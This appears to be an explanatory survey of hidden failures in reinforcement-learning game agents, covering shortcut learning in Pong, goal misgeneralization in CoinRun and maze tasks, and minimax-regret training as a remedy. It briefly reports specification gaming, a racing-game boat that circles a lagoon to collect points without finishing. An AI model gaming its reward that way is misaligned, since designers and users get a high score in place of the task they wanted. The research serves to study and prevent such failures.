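# Hidden failures in learned game-playing agents

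## What a game-playing agent learns and what makes a failure hidden

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers have long tested it on games because games have fixed rules and a score, and can be repeated as often as computing power allows. Agents trained this way have surpassed the best human players at chess and Go, and play many Atari video games well. Some of them still fail, reliably and sometimes absurdly, when they meet a level, opponent or position that their developers never tried. How this can happen depends on exactly what training rewards.

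### The training objective

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen or the stones on a board, and takes an action. The game then advances and gives the agent a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and in the agents discussed here a neural network stores it. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of its introduction to the field, distinguishes the observation from the state, which is the complete description of the game at that moment, because an observation may leave things out. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Its return is the sum of the rewards in that episode, often with later rewards counting for less.

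In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to navigate a maze of 8 by 8 cells. The agent sees a color image of the maze and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. An agent that reaches the cross on its tenth move therefore gets a total reward of 1 − 9 × 0.1 = 0.1, while one that never reaches it gets −200 × 0.1 = −20.

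Every training episode takes place in a new maze, so training raises an average over mazes and not the return in any particular one. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes this objective as an expected return over a distribution of levels. In slightly simplified notation:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{c} p(c)\, R(\pi, c)$$

Here $c$ is a level, $R(\pi, c)$ is policy $\pi$'s average return on that level, and $p(c)$ is how often that level appears in training. The frequencies $p(c)$ together form the training distribution.

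An agent's average score weights each type of level by how often it appears. Suppose a platform game awards 10 points for finishing a level and nothing otherwise, and one level in 200 requires climbing down a ladder to reach the exit. A policy that finishes every ordinary level but fails every ladder level averages 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 0 = 9.95 points. A policy that can use ladders but fails at random in one game out of 200 has the same average, so the two look the same on a chart of training progress. Learning to use ladders would raise the first policy's average by at most 0.05 points, so training does little to encourage it.

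If the frequencies change while the policy stays the same, the average can fall. It drops to 5 if half the levels have ladders, and to 0 if an opponent or a level designer can force a ladder into every game. If a situation never occurs in training, its $p(c)$ is zero and the objective doesn't constrain what the policy does there. Brown and Young make this point about mazes with pairs of objects that their agents had never met together. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's weights can both do well in training but behave differently on new inputs. Which one training arrives at depends on the network's built-in biases and partly on luck, such as its random starting weights.

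### Training, self-play and search

A policy network typically outputs a probability for each available action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. The weights start out random, so the agent plays randomly at first. After the agent plays a batch of episodes, the training program estimates whether each action led to a higher or lower return than the policy gets on average from that situation. It then shifts the weights slightly to make the better actions more probable and the worse ones less. This step uses the policy gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises expected return fastest. OpenAI's *Part 3* covers the mathematics. The cycle repeats many times; Brown and Young ran theirs for 3 million game steps per training stage. The corrections come only from situations the agent reached, but the same weights also determine what it does in all other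 situations.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The best-known case is AlphaZero, a program by the AI laboratory DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play with no knowledge beyond the rules, and that it later played 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, without losing any. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the training data as a queue in which new games replace older ones. The training distribution in self-play therefore consists of positions that the agent and its copies reach through their own play, rather than positions someone selected, and it changes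 as they improve. A kind of position that none of them has a reason to enter can stay rare through millions of games.

AlphaZero and its successors also look ahead before they move, with a method that bears the name Monte Carlo tree search. The network for this has two outputs: the policy head gives a probability for each move, which *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) likens to a "first glance" at the board, and the value head estimates how the game will end. The search grows a tree of possible continuations one playout at a time. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program. At each fork, the playout follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

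$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

where $V(c)$ is the average estimate over everything explored so far behind that move, $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for it, and $N(c)$ is the number of playouts that have already gone through it, its visits. The sum runs over all moves at that fork. Moves that look good get more visits, and so do moves that the search has neglected, in proportion to how plausible the policy head rates them. When the budget of visits runs out, the program plays the most visited move.

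The search also provides training targets for the network. Silver and colleagues adjust AlphaZero's network so that its move probabilities come closer to the share of search visits each move received, and its value estimate comes closer to the final result of the game. Better probabilities improve the search, which then produces better targets. KataGo trained this way on 4.2 million games in 19 days.

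Search can correct a network's misjudgment, but the formula also shows that it can miss a good move, because the same network's estimates guide which moves it explores. KataGo scores a move with no visits up to 0.2 below the estimate for the current position, and the second term has to make up the difference. If the policy head rates a move at 1 percent and the explored alternatives all look about as good as the current position, the search with Wu's constants first tries the move after roughly 500 playouts. At 0.1 percent, it takes about 35,000. AlphaZero used 800 playouts per move in training. To give good but unlikely-looking moves a chance to surface during training, Wu added random noise to the probabilities at the root of the tree and set a minimum number of playouts for moves that get any.

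### When a failure is hidden

A hidden failure is a fault in a trained policy that the developer's tests did not show and that appears under conditions the policy meets later. Whether a fault is hidden depends on the tests, so one team may be familiar with a fault that another team, testing the same network on a different set of games, has never seen.

The later conditions are those of deployment, which can mean different things for a game agent. It can mean facing public opponents. Wu put KataGo's code and trained networks online, so anyone can play it as often as they like and look for weaknesses. Deployment can also mean new levels. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games whose levels a program generates from a seed number, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and then evaluate on the full range. A driving policy may move to another simulator with different physics or graphics,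 or from a simulator to a physical machine. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* points out that when a policy moves to a physical machine, the dynamics and the observations generally change but the reward probably does not.

Researchers often report the generalization gap, which is the difference between the average return on training levels and on test levels. The gap is useful but a weak safeguard, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. Both figures are also averages, so the results on the ladder levels still don't show up in them.

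People often confuse a failure that nobody has seen with one that nobody understands. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a failure that was seen before it was understood. They trained an agent on a version of CoinRun, a Procgen platform game, in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. This test revealed the failure but not its cause, because "move right" and "go to the tall wall that faces left" both fit the agent's behavior. Further experiments favored "move right".

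Researchers can find unseen failures by running more games or choosing them better. To explain a failure they have already seen, they need experiments that separate the candidate causes, or they need to examine the network's internals. They can also find the cause before the failure appears. For example, someone who discovers that a Pong policy steers by the opponent's paddle has found a weakness before the agent loses a game because of it.

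### Three kinds of failure

Failures also differ in what goes wrong, and three kinds recur in the literature.

- **Loss of competence:** the policy stops doing anything sensible. When Shah and colleagues flipped an agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the policy competently pursues, in a new situation, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The same agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner, and when its partner took a wrong order it kept following and piled up penalties.
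- **Specification gaming:** the policy scores high on the stated reward by means the designer did not intend. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a boat in a racing game circled a lagoon to hit the same three targets again and again, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

The return helps identify the kind of failure. It stays high under specification gaming, because the reward itself is at fault, and falls when the agent has lost a skill or pursues the wrong goal. Those two are harder to tell apart. Shah and colleagues ask whether the behavior amounts to doing some other task well, and whether the agent still has the abilities that the intended task needs. The distinction matters in practice because a stuck agent earns a return near zero, while one that skillfully follows the wrong partner ends up far below zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep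 Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual repairs can backfire. If an agent plans with a model of its world and a skewed estimate of reward, making the model more accurate makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

The borders between these kinds of failure are partly a matter of convention. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) counts the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. By that definition, always putting the coin at the right-hand end in CoinRun could count as specifying the task badly. The narrower definition, which counts only the stated reward, is useful because it separates CoinRun from the boat race, and the two need different fixes.

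### Failure criteria and levels of access

A person or program must decide whether an episode counts as a failure. Software testers call the rule for deciding this an oracle, though "failure criterion" is a plainer name. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes the full record of an episode's states, actions and rewards and returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. A test case in the paper is a starting state plus a key that fixes all the randomness in the game, so a policy that always takes its most probable action produces the same episode every time.

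The failures a test finds depend on its criterion for failure. *Learning from the Test* (2026) looks for crashes and other catastrophic failures, but also for "optimality bugs", where the policy does worse than it could have. A crash is easy to recognize, but identifying an optimality bug requires some idea of what better play would have been. A criterion that checks only the score would not flag the boat in the lagoon. A criterion can also be too strict, because failing a level that no player could finish is not evidence of a fault in the policy. Betten and colleagues therefore keep a test case only if at least one policy out of a set gets through. Similarly, a loss in Go is weak evidence of a fault if the opponent was stronger, but it is worth a closer look if the agent lost a position that any club player would hold.

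The remaining variable is how much of the agent a tester can inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access to AI systems in general. With black-box access, a tester chooses inputs and observes outputs, which for a game agent means setting up situations and recording the play. *Learning from the Test* works this way, so its method can also be used on proprietary agents whose weights are unavailable. Gray-box access adds some internal quantities, which for a Go program might be the move probabilities and the estimated chance of winning. White-box access lets the tester examine the whole network, including its weights and activations, and retrain it. More access allows more kinds of test, though what a tester can conclude at each level is a separate question.

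Casper and colleagues add another category, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developers built the system, including code, training data and documentation. This access would have helped a great deal with CoinRun, because anyone reading the program that generated the training levels can quickly see that it always places the coin at the right-hand end. KataGo's weights and code are both public, so people who want to beat it can study it as closely as its maintainers can.

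## Shortcuts that work only in the training game

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with success in the training game but isn't what makes an action right. A policy that relies on one can play well for millions of games, because its score suffers only when the cue no longer indicates the right action. The best-documented case is Pong, Atari's table-tennis game, where several kinds of agent steer by the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

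### How a shortcut forms

In Pong, the agent and a built-in opponent each move a paddle up and down on opposite sides of the screen. A player scores a point by getting the ball past the other paddle, and the first to 21 wins, so the final difference in points lies between −21 and 21. The opponent is scripted to move up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation of more than 99 percent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

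A toy version of the game shows why the reward doesn't settle which one it uses. Suppose the policy computes the height to which it should move its own paddle, in pixels above the middle of the screen, as

$$\text{aim} = w_b\, b + w_e\, e$$

where $b$ is the height of the ball, $e$ is the height of the opponent's paddle, and training adjusts the weights $w_b$ and $w_e$. The right aim is $b$. In ordinary Pong $e$ is almost equal to $b$, so the aim comes out as roughly $(w_b + w_e)\,b$, and any two weights that add up to 1 return the ball. A policy with weights (1, 0) follows the ball, one with (0, 1) follows the paddle, and one with (0.5, 0.5) uses both. All of them make the same moves and collect the same reward. The policy gradient pushes the sum of the weights toward 1 and leaves the split open, and once the sum is right there is no error left to learn from.

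Suppose the opponent's paddle is frozen 20 pixels below the middle and the ball arrives 40 pixels above the middle. The first policy, which follows only the ball, aims at 40 and returns it. The second, which follows only the opponent's paddle, aims at −20. The third gives each half the weight, so it aims at 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−20) = 10 and misses the ball by 30 pixels.

The split depends on how easily the network can learn from each cue. Pong's ball flickers, so it is missing from some frames. If $b$ reads as 0 in those frames, a policy with weights (1, 0) moves toward the middle of the screen whenever the ball vanishes. Only (0, 1) always aims correctly, so training favors the paddle outright. Real agents see several recent frames at once and can partly make up for the missing ball, so the effect should be weaker for them. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that their agents came to rely on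 the paddle because of the flicker. This is plausible, but their experiments test whether agents use the paddle, not why.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine had described the same problem earlier in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions and gets no reward. They named it causal confusion, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings the light is an excellent predictor of braking, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the road. When the network drives the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake. They reproduced the effect in Atari games by drawing the player's previous action on the screen. Imitators with this extra information played worse than those without it.

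An agent that learned to drive that car by trial and error would soon discover the mistake, because it would crash and lose reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct causal confusion when the agent's own behavior separates the two cues. But in Pong the opponent follows the ball whatever the agent does, so practice alone won't separate the ball's movement from the opponent's.

### Freezing the opponent's paddle

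Delfosse and colleagues noticed the shortcut while inspecting an agent whose policy they could read as a decision tree over the objects on the screen. The tree chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Saliency maps of ordinary pixel-based agents had not revealed the shortcut, because they marked both paddles and the ball as important. To check whether the pixel-based agents had the same fault, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent then performed at about the level of random play.

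A Pong screen with a paddle missing is unlike anything in training, so a network could fail this test for reasons that have little to do with following the paddle. A second change, LazyEnemy, reduces this problem. The opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent has hit it back. Every object keeps its usual shape and color, and only the relation between the opponent's paddle and the ball changes.

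Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) built the modified Pong in *HackAtari* by altering the console's memory while the game runs, because the source code of the Atari games isn't public. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, numbers 21 and 50. Writing a new value into cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing into cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. The program compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier to tell which way the ball is moving. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, the program puts the opponent back at the height where it last touched the ball.

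Agents trained on ordinary Pong with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, averaged 16.0 points on that game and −12.6 on LazyEnemy. Agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start averaged 18.1 on it. The changed game is therefore no harder to learn, and its screen contains everything an agent needs to win. Random play scores about −20, so the agents from ordinary Pong kept a little of their skill, perhaps because the frozen paddle still marks where the ball set off.

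### Simpler versions of 17 Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) studied how common such failures are in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. By then the HackAtari collection had grown from 50 variations of 16 games to more than 224 variations of 33 games. Most of them make a game simpler or change only its appearance. Some are easy to produce once someone has found the right memory cells. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a ten-lane road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colors of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black.

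The study covered 32 variations of 17 games and six algorithms that learn from pixels. DQN, the first deep network to play many Atari games from the screen alone, estimates the return of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. C51, M-DQN and i-DQN refine it. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly, and IMPALA was designed to gather experience on many machines in parallel. The researchers also tested object-based agents, whose inputs describe or outline the objects on the screen. The pixel-based agents had trained for 200 million frames, only on the original games. Each then played 30 episodes of every version, spread over three random seeds.

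To compare games with different scoring, the authors compute a performance change:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

The performance change is the relative change in $M - R$ from the original game to the modified one, where $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play. In this study, PPO scored 18 on ordinary Pong and −15 on LazyEnemy, while random play scored −20.6 on both. PPO's performance change is therefore (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, or about −85 percent. A value of −100 percent means the agent is no better than random play on the modified game. Subtracting the random score corrects for variations that award more points. In Asterix, for example, the random score rises from 219 to 2,063 when the player's character becomes Obelix.

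An online experiment with human players tested whether the changes really made the games easier. It covered 15 of the games, with one variation each. Each participant played one game, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, 15 minutes on the original and 15 minutes on the variation, and could earn a bonus for high scores. The analysis includes 128 people and excludes those who didn't finish, stopped playing or had technical trouble. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation replaces the maze.

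The table gives a selection of scores from Blüml and colleagues, each as original → variation.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Boxing: player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
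| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

All the algorithms performed much worse across the full set of variations. When the cars in Freeway are stopped, the chicken only has to walk straight up, yet DQN, C51 and i-DQN all scored 0. In Space Invaders, DQN lost almost nine tenths of its points when the shields were moved by three pixels, a change many people wouldn't notice.

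A single variation can also be misleading. HackAtari has a second version of Freeway with stopped cars, which differs in where the cars stand. On this version, PPO scored 39, better than on the original game, while IMPALA fell from 33 to 11. Changing the positions of the stopped cars thus reverses the ranking of the two algorithms, so the agents depend on something more specific than moving traffic.

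IMPALA held up best among the pixel-based agents. Its typical score across the variations stayed above that of professional game testers, while the other algorithms' scores fell much further. It still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the comparison with people, including all of it in Bank Heist and Kangaroo. Its advantage comes from games such as Pong, Space Invaders and StarGunner, where its performance fell little or even improved.

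It is unclear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues point to its training method, including the way it corrects for slightly outdated experience, but IMPALA also uses a larger network than DQN. PPO could have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper is inconsistent about which network PPO used. According to the main text it was DQN's, and according to the appendix it was IMPALA's. The researchers also had to run IMPALA with different software on a different machine. I expect a controlled comparison of several training methods on the same network would be more useful here than testing more games.

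Object-based agents had an obvious advantage when only the colors changed. In Boxing, when the agent's boxer turned red, pixel-based PPO fell from 99 to −1. Of two agents that saw masks of the objects instead of the raw picture, one fell from 94 to 80 and the other stayed at 96. SCoBots, the type of agent whose readable decision tree had exposed the Pong shortcut, had the smallest overall loss, about 20 percent of the human-normalized score. They lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games.

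Most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in the object-based agents' performance. This makes sense because an agent that receives the positions of both paddles and the ball as clean numbers can follow the wrong paddle in Pong just as well as one that sees pixels, and in the original experiment it did. However, the two mask-based agents scored 18 and 19 on ordinary Pong and 12 on LazyEnemy, so agents don't always learn the shortcut, even when they can see the opponent.

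### Shortcut or poor adaptation?

One objection is that an agent trained on only one game can't be expected to cope with another, so a lower score on a changed game may show only that the agent adapts poorly, and nothing about how it plays the original. Blüml and colleagues accept this objection for changes that make a game harder, which most earlier studies had used. In their own tests, they reply, people score at least as well on the changed games as on the originals. They argue that an agent that had learned the skills the game requires should also manage a variation that is easier for people, and that its failure shows it had been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

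The data from the human players support the first half of this reply, with some reservations. Everyone played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and no group kept playing the original for comparison. Practice could explain a small gain like the one in Space Invaders, but it is much less likely to explain the one in Frostbite, where the average rose more than fivefold. Comparing percentages also somewhat favors the people, because they were beginners with plenty of room to improve, while PPO was close to the maximum of 100 in Boxing and had little. After the color change, PPO and the people both scored about −1 in Boxing.

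I find the second half of the reply weaker, because an agent can fail at a game that has become easier for people without having learned a shortcut like the one in Pong. People know from experience outside the game that a boxer in red is still a boxer. A network trained on only one color may have learned the right rule about where to stand and when to punch, but fail to locate its own boxer when the color changes. Calling its reliance on color a shortcut would extend the word to every dependence on anything that stayed constant in training.

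Kangaroo is a less clear example of a shortcut. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. *HackAtari* (Delfosse et al., 2024) tested agents from the original game on a version without monkeys and coconuts, which removes that source of points, and they scored 0. As a control, PPO agents trained on the modified version also scored 0. They had nothing misleading to rely on and still didn't learn to climb, at least in the 10 million frames they had. The score of 0 for agents from the original game therefore shows that they never learned to climb, and there is no need to suppose that they followed a false cue.

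The same control strengthens the case in two other games. In Ms. Pac-Man, PPO's score fell from 2,312 to 456 in a new maze, but agents trained in that maze reached 2,228. In a version of Boxing that removes one of the player's arms, the score fell from 90.9 to 1.9, and training on that version brought it to 82.2. PPO can therefore learn to play these variations, but training on the original games alone didn't teach it to.

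For most of the 32 variations, the evidence is a drop in score, which shows that the policy depends on something that never varied in training, but not what that something is. Pong is the exception because several independent findings support the same explanation: the correlation between ball and paddle, a decision tree that visibly uses the paddle, failures both when the paddle disappears and when it freezes, and the successful repair described below. I have high confidence in the Pong shortcut and much less in any particular explanation for Freeway or Frostbite. The title of the 2025 paper makes a much broader claim than either, although a footnote narrows "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simplifications like these.

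### Breaking the correlation

The most direct repair is to remove the misleading cue. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects their decision-tree agent could use, then retrained it. The new agent played well both on ordinary Pong and with the opponent invisible. An agent can win without seeing the opponent by returning the ball at steep angles that are hard to catch. This repair is easy when the inputs are a list of named objects, but much harder when they are pixels.

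The alternative is to make the two cues disagree during training. Like the ladder levels in the earlier example, such episodes affect training only in proportion to their frequency, and they almost never occur in ordinary Pong. One recent estimate of how common they need to be comes from outside games. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied language-model agents that use reinforcement learning to learn when to call a tool, with superficial cues in the prompt that correlated with needing one. The shortcut largely disappeared once the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80 percent, which suggests that a few exceptions aren't enough. However, the result comes from synthetic datasets, and the threshold could easily differ for an Atari agent because the penalty for a mistake and the difficulty of learning the proper cue are different. The same experiments suggest that agents may become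 more prone to such shortcuts as they get better at using a tool, so more training on the same data may not fix the problem.

Editing a game's memory can change only what is stored there, which excludes the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, so producing enough varied games used to be slow. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that anyone can edit their rules directly. The rewritten games also run on graphics processors, where PPO completes 100 million steps in under an hour. On 15 of these games, PPO agents again performed worse under most changes, including simplifications. In Kangaroo and Bank Heist, agents found the same shortcuts as in the original games, which suggests that the shortcuts come from the games' design rather than a quirk of the old software. *JAXtari* proposes varying the rules and graphics throughout training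 as a remedy but does not test it.

They also caution that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, which makes a lower score hard to interpret. This problem affects some of the earlier work too, including the Kangaroo example. Nearly all the Atari evidence here comes from overlapping teams around one group at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The code is public, so other laboratories could check the results fairly easily.

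Both repairs require someone to identify the cue first. Pong had been a standard test for deep reinforcement learning for about a decade before Delfosse and colleagues reported that agents trained on it were relying on the opponent's paddle.

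## Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

The Pong agents played badly once the opponent's paddle stopped tracking the ball. In goal misgeneralization, an agent instead keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this in trained agents, and their CoinRun experiment remains the usual example.

### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they put the coin at a random reachable place instead, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin.

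The researchers name two conditions for this kind of failure. The training levels must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new levels, and some other goal must coincide with the intended one throughout training. CoinRun met both, because its layouts and obstacles changed from level to level while the coin's position didn't. Moving right is probably also easier to learn than finding the coin, because the coin takes up only a few pixels.

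An agent that ignores the coin still hits it fairly often by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50 percent. In one recorded level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it, which suggests that it wasn't trying to collect the coin. Someone who saw only the 59 percent might think it was trying and was mediocre at it.

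The coin may still have had some influence. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would miss a coin it could not see, and their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than that.

### What drew the agent to the right

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it.

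The same experiment showed that two parts of the agent had learned different goals. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the return to come and so helps training decide which moves to reinforce. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been, and fell once the agent had passed through. In a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference to the estimate. The critic had therefore learned to associate high return with the wall instead of the coin, while the actor had learned to run right, even beyond the wall, where the critic's estimate was lower.

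The agent may not have detected the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a CoinRun agent handed control to an expert agent whenever it was unusually unsure of its next move. It did so mostly at the end wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Asking for help at random moments worked better than this.

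They then trained a separate network on the test levels to control when the agent asks. With the screen as input, the network triggered a request in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With only the agent's internal features as input, it triggered requests less often when the coin was present (6.1 percent) than when it was absent (13.4 percent), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. That is plausible but not proven, because the network may have relied on ledges because they were a more useful cue. Langosco and colleagues' saliency maps of the critic occasionally marked the coin. Training a classifier to read the coin's position from the agent's features would be a more direct test.

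### Corners, keys and yellow lines

Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures in mazes. When the cheese that a mouse had to find always lay in the upper right corner during training, the mouse kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. (Other researchers later steered such a mouse by changing values inside its network.)

In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, and only opening chests gives a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Even in training, collecting keys never matched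 the reward exactly, so an agent can learn a wrong goal that doesn't fit the training data perfectly.

In another experiment, an agent seemed to prefer color over shape. Langosco and colleagues trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way.

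Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different explanation after training more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze. The network receives the screen as three images, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can find a yellow line through either. An agent that relies on the red channel tends to overlook a green line and go to a yellow gem, while one that relies on the green channel can detect both. Given a choice between the two objects, many agents preferred the green line and others the yellow gem, although their training differed only in the random seed. The channel an agent relied on explained about half of the variation between agents in the original test, so there may be other causes. They also found that in the original maze,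 shrinking the picture for the network erased line-shaped objects about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time.

Some random seeds produced very unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Testing one trained agent may therefore miss a fault that another run of the same program would produce.

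### How much variety training needs

The obvious remedy for CoinRun is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that more randomization helped further. At 2 percent, the agent had little incentive to pursue the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41 percent of the randomized levels, as Armstrong's results suggest, it loses an average of about 0.02 × 0.41 × 10 = 0.08 points out of 10 per level.

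Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every level but kept it within the rightmost 20 percent. The trained agents also found coins elsewhere in the level. The cheese maze required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. It is hard to know in advance how much variety a game needs, and as in Pong, someone has to identify the misleading cue first.

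### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way of training that searches for the revealing levels automatically. Regret on a level is the difference between the best return any policy could average there and the return of the current policy. In the notation used earlier for returns:

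$$G(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} R(\pi', c) - R(\pi, c)$$

A level that is impossible to finish has zero regret, because no policy could do better than the agent. Regret is therefore a better guide for choosing training levels than a low score, which would favor impossible levels.

Standard training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training assumes that an adversary picks the mix, and looks for the policy that does best against the worst choice:

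$$\min_{\pi} \max_{p} \sum_{c} p(c)\, G(\pi, c)$$

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 out of 100 training mazes, and reaching it gives 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop at any average within 0.02 of the best, it can stop at this mouse. But an adversary can give the mouse only mazes where the cheese is out of its way. The mouse then scores 0 when it could have scored 1, so its regret is 1, the highest possible, and training strongly pushes the mouse to change.

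Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. They call a level distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for the wrong goal there but clearly suboptimal for the right one. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall can't exceed the share of distinguishing levels in training. If training can end with a shortfall of that size, it can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, since that depends on what the network learns most easily.

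Under minimax regret, the best possible policy plays every level optimally, so its regret is always zero. A policy within 0.02 of that has at most 0.02 regret on any level, so it averages at most 0.02 below optimal on whatever mix of levels it plays later. This guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have chosen, and it assumes that the policy's observations identify the level and that the reward is correct even on rare levels.

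The experiments used three grid worlds. The table gives the share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed for the agent to reliably learn the right goal.

| Grid world | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese elsewhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
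| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

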